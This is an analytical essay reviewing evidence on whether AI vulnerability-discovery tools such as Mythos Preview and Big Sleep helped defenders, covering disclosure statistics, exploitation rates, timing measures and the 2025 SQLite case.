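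The number of flaws that attackers are known to use has grown much more slowly than the number of CVE records. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) puts the growth at 13% by the middle of 2026, when CVE records were up 49% on the year before. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, which keeps a larger catalogue than CISA, identified 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025. VulnCheck found nearly 500 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026), a pace about 13% faster than in 2025.

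These catalogues list a flaw once, however many people attackers harm with it. The flaw behind EternalBlue, which WannaCry used to infect more than 200,000 computers, counts the same as one used against a single company. Attacks can therefore rise sharply while the number of exploited flaws stays steady.

### Thirteen firms with early access

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tried to isolate the effect of a single tool, Mythos Preview, by comparing firms that had early access to it through Anthropic's Project Glasswing with firms that did not. The 13 firms with access are IBM, which joined in May 2026, and the twelve launch partners, which include Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models throughout the study. Mosk also used 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as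 Oracle, Adobe and Intel, but only up to May 2026, because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access on 2 June without naming them.

His method, difference-in-differences, compares the growth of two groups. Suppose firms with access went from 20 disclosed flaws a month to 60, while firms without access went from 4 to 6. The first group tripled and the second grew by half, so the estimated effect of access would be 3 / 1.5 = 2, a doubling. Mosk applied this method to the six months before and after the April 2026 launch. He added one to each firm's monthly count and took the logarithm, which measures proportional growth and stops the largest firms from dominating the result. His main estimate is 0.784, or a factor of e^0.784 = 2.19. Firms with access therefore disclosed about 120% more flaws than they would have if they had grown like the Chinese firms.

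He then varied the comparison to see whether the result held. The percentages below follow from his coefficients.

| Version of the test | Estimated increase in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, against 267 Chinese firms | 119% |
| Leaving out Google | 100% |
| Leaving out Anthropic | 137% |
| Allowing for the Glasswing firms' own trend since January 2024 | 99% |
| Modelling the counts directly instead of their logarithms | 211% |
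| Separating out access to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 | 63% |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 40% |
| Pretending the launch was a year earlier | −3% |

With only 13 treated firms, ordinary standard errors can make a result look too certain, so Mosk also estimated the effect separately for each firm and tested the average of the 13 estimates. If access had no effect, an average this far from zero would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times. The increase was largest for high-impact flaws, which rose about two and a half times, and it included flaws that no sanitizer detects, such as missing permission checks. The firms were not simply releasing old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

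### What early access explains

Some increase is well established, but it is less clear how much of it Mythos Preview caused. The estimate that uses non-Chinese firms as the comparison is a third of the main one. Timing explains part of the gap, since the increase relative to the Chinese firms was also only about 27% and 68% in the first two months, measured from February. After that, the non-Chinese firms are no longer a clean comparison. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, published 28 flaws a month before April, 67 in April and May, and 719 from June to September. This rise supports Mosk's account if Oracle gained access in June. Otherwise, it shows that other tools can have an equally large effect.

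Anthropic also selected the firms, picking large US companies with widely used software and strong security teams. These firms might have expanded their searches in spring 2026 anyway, with whatever models were available. The Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's models, so the comparison may credit Mythos Preview with the effect of Anthropic's public models. When Mosk allows for Opus 4.6 separately, the effect of Mythos Preview falls to 63%. This check may understate the effect, because the partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and the check attributes some of its effect to Opus. In the version that models the counts directly, the check makes little difference.

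The two groups did not differ significantly in the months before access, and the pretend launch had no effect. Both results suggest that the gap was not already widening before access. But the estimates for the earlier months go as low as −0.48, or 38% fewer disclosures relative to February, so the test could have missed a moderate trend.

The best evidence that access to Mythos Preview had an effect is who found the flaws. Before access, the average Glasswing firm published 4 flaws a month that its own team had found, and afterwards it published 32. But reports from outside the firm rose by more, from 18 to 54 a month, and most of the additional ones came from individual researchers with no stated employer. Researchers outside the Glasswing firms had no access to Mythos Preview, so public AI tools, or more interest in these firms' products, must explain much of the rise.

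After the launch, established outside researchers shifted from Glasswing firms' code to other firms' code. Mosk tracked 7,237 outside researchers who had been credited with a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Newcomers' reports more than offset the decline in Glasswing firms' code. Mosk suggests that the shift spreads the security benefit to other software, but notes that the decline may partly continue an earlier trend.

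### Chinese firms as a comparison group

China's disclosure rules could distort the comparison. Since September 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and nobody may share details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. The rules would not distort the comparison if their effect stayed constant, because the method compares growth. But if the authorities had begun to hold back more flaws in April 2026, the Glasswing firms' relative growth would look too large.

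Mosk looked for signs of this and found none. Chinese vendors issued 62 identifiers a month for their own flaws after the launch, up from 46. Organisations that can publish a flaw without the vendor's cooperation issued 123 a month, up from 99, so their share of the total hardly changed. More independent researchers were credited with finding flaws in Chinese products. This is good evidence against a visible tightening of the rules, though Mosk concedes that no public data can show flaws that never reached a database.

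The makeup of the group is a bigger weakness. Five firms account for about two-thirds of the group's vulnerabilities, and the two largest contributors, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. One outside database, VulDB, issues 44% of the group's CVE identifiers. The number it issued for Chinese products fell from 172 in April to 18 in July, for reasons that seem unrelated to the firms. Limiting the group to 27 well-known Chinese technology firms reduces the estimated increase to about 90%, which is still large.

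### A smaller share of a larger total

Mosk dates an attack by the first public evidence of it in CISA's or VulnCheck's catalogue. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms (95% range 0.1 to 1.8 points). Most of the fall came from zero-days, here meaning flaws that attackers were already using when the record appeared.

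The result depends on the period and the comparison group. Against the Chinese firms, the fall is statistically significant within one month but not within three. Against the non-Chinese firms, it is significant within three months but not within one. Only the fall in the share of zero-days is significant against both groups. The Chinese comparison is especially fragile because, in the main study window, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms'. The first evidence of an attack on a Chinese product typically takes 175 days to appear, so a one-month window misses most of these attacks. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

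Even if the decline is real, it could come from firms publishing more flaws rather than from anyone preventing attacks. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms together published about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these, or 1.9%, within three months. In April and May 2026 the firms published about 675 a month. If attackers still exploited 6.5 of each month's flaws, the share would fall to 1.0%.

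Mosk tested this by counting the exploited flaws, and found that the number did not change relative to the non-Chinese firms. He concludes that the share was lower because the firms added flaws that attackers were not using. He says the counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but only some of them do. The 95% range for flaws exploited within three months runs from a fall of 68% to a rise of 38%, but for those exploited within one month it runs from a fall of 54% to a rise of 164%, which includes a doubling.

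A public forecasting system that estimates each flaw's chance of attack rated the added flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. If those forecasts were right, twice as many flaws should have led to roughly twice as many exploited ones. But early forecasts depend largely on a flaw's type and on whether exploit code exists, and they give little indication of whether attackers would have found the flaw themselves.

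Three explanations fit these results. Attackers might never have found the additional flaws, they might have found them later if nobody had repaired them, or they may have had more flaws than they could use. Only the second means that the search prevented attacks. If it is correct, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, which has not happened so far. But the test is weak because the Glasswing firms have about four zero-days a month and the comparison covers only two months after the launch. About eight would be expected in that time, and chance alone would produce four or fewer about one time in ten.

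Mosk is careful about this when discussing zero-days, saying he has found evidence for the premise of pre-emption but not of pre-emption itself. The abstract is easier to misread, because its claim that AI helped defenders fix more flaws before attackers exploited them also covers flaws that attackers never wanted to exploit.

### Why the measures of speed disagree

Public records differ on whether attackers are getting faster. Google's threat researchers measure the average time between a patch and the first known attack. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, it fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, the first known attack came before the patch. But VulnCheck's share of flaws exploited by the day of their record has gone up and down, and Lbath and colleagues'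 median has hardly moved.

| Measure | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google: mean days from patch to first attack | Exploited flaws that its researchers track | −1 in 2024, −7 in 2025 |
| Lbath and colleagues: median days from CVE record to CISA listing | Those CISA listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 every year since 2022 |
| VulnCheck: share exploited by the day of the CVE record | All newly exploited flaws, old and new | 23.6% in 2024, 29.0% in 2025, 23.4% in early 2026 |
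| VulnCheck: median days from CVE record to its catalogue | The same | 120 in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |

A small example shows that these figures are compatible. Suppose ten flaws receive a patch and a CVE record on the same day, and attackers first exploit seven of them 3 days after that date and the other three 30 days before it. The mean is (7 × 3 − 3 × 30) / 10 = −6.9 days, the median is 3 days, and the share exploited by the day of the record is 30%. If the three early attacks had begun only 10 days before the record, the mean would be −0.9 days, but the median and the share would be the same. The change in the mean from −1 to −7 days could therefore come entirely from attackers secretly using a minority of flaws for longer.

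Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) interprets the negative mean as exploitation "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". In the example, attackers exploit three in ten flaws before a patch is released. The sample may also make early attacks look more common than they are. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response company, bases the report's metrics on its own investigations of targeted attacks, whose victims are more likely to face skilled attackers. Most of the fall in the mean came before AI could have caused it. Lbath and colleagues point out that the mean was already down to 5 days in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software.

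The two medians differ because Lbath and colleagues leave out slow cases. Suppose seven flaws enter a catalogue 0, 2, 4, 80, 200, 400 and 900 days after their records. The median of all seven is 80 days, but the median of the four that took less than 90 days is 3. If attackers speed up and the fifth flaw enters after 60 days instead of 200, the median of all seven falls to 60, but the median of those under 90 days rises to 4. A 90-day limit allows a fair comparison between years, but it can hide faster attacks on older flaws.

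VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) treats the fall from 120 to 80 days as an acceleration of this kind, but the large increase in new records could also explain it. When a much larger share of all known flaws is recent, a larger share of newly exploited ones will probably be recent too, even if attackers take just as long to exploit each one. To separate the two effects, VulnCheck would have to track each month's newly published flaws for the same length of time.

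Counts of exploited flaws can rise without any change in speed. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025 and eleven in 2026, with 22 in August alone. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged 9.4, which could easily differ from eight by chance, but the August count is harder to explain that way. Google's count covers all vendors and includes the summer, while Mosk's comparison of counts covers selected firms and ends with flaws published in May. The two therefore do not conflict, and neither shows that zero-days have become rarer.

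### AI in real attacks

VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI (1.3%), which Garrity (2026) calls a strong sign that AI-assisted discovery has not yet produced a wave of AI-driven attacks. But that rate is ordinary. In Mosk's data, attackers had exploited 1.4 to 1.6% of flaws from firms outside Glasswing by October 2026, and those flaws had been public for longer. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

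Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that frontier models seem more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The 1.3% figure supports this only weakly. If an attacker finds a flaw with AI and a security company later notices the attack, the public record will credit the company. An attacker can also use AI to exploit a flaw that a person found.

Individual cases show that attackers use these tools. In May 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a zero-day exploit that attackers had obtained, which bypassed two-factor authentication and which AI had apparently written. The code contained an invented severity score and textbook-style comments, which suggest AI authorship but which more careful attackers could easily remove. In September, the company Gambit Security reported a campaign in which autonomous agents were breaking into hundreds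 of online retailers at a cost of about $25 per target. Lbath and colleagues accept that such incidents happen, but found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

Attackers can also benefit when AI finds a flaw. After an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in remote-access software from BeyondTrust, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure and five more did so within a week. Without the agent, the flaw might have stayed hidden or an attacker might have found it first, and the records cannot show which would have happened.

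The amount of public exploit code is a poor measure of the danger. Mosk found that the number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Attackers may have had more code than they could use, or some of the code may not work. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws from 2025 and found that AI-generated code accounted for much of the growth, and that some of this code did not work or was misleading.

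### The SQLite flaw of 2025

The clearest claim that a defender's AI stopped an attack concerns SQLite, a small database built into phones, browsers and many other programs. In July 2025, Google said its agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965, that only attackers had known about. Google's threat researchers had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw but could not tell which one. Google used these signs to direct Big Sleep's search, and SQLite's developers released a fix. Google said it had prevented an imminent attack, and believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled a real-world attempt to exploit a flaw.

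The 2025 discovery is better evidence of prevention than an ordinary one because an attacker was reportedly planning to exploit the flaw. Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw in 2024, which the developers fixed before it reached a released version, but nothing suggested that attackers were looking for that one. In Rescorla's comparison, the chance that attackers would find the 2025 flaw on their own was already 100%, so the usual argument for leaving it undisclosed did not apply.

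Outsiders can confirm that the flaw existed and that the developers fixed it, but not the rest of Google's claim, because Google did not publish the attackers' traces, name the group or show that it had a working exploit. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to be able to run their own database commands inside a program that used SQLite, which many programs do not allow. Programs that include their own copy of SQLite had to adopt the fix separately. Google could strengthen its claim considerably by releasing the original clues so that other researchers could check whether they point to this flaw.
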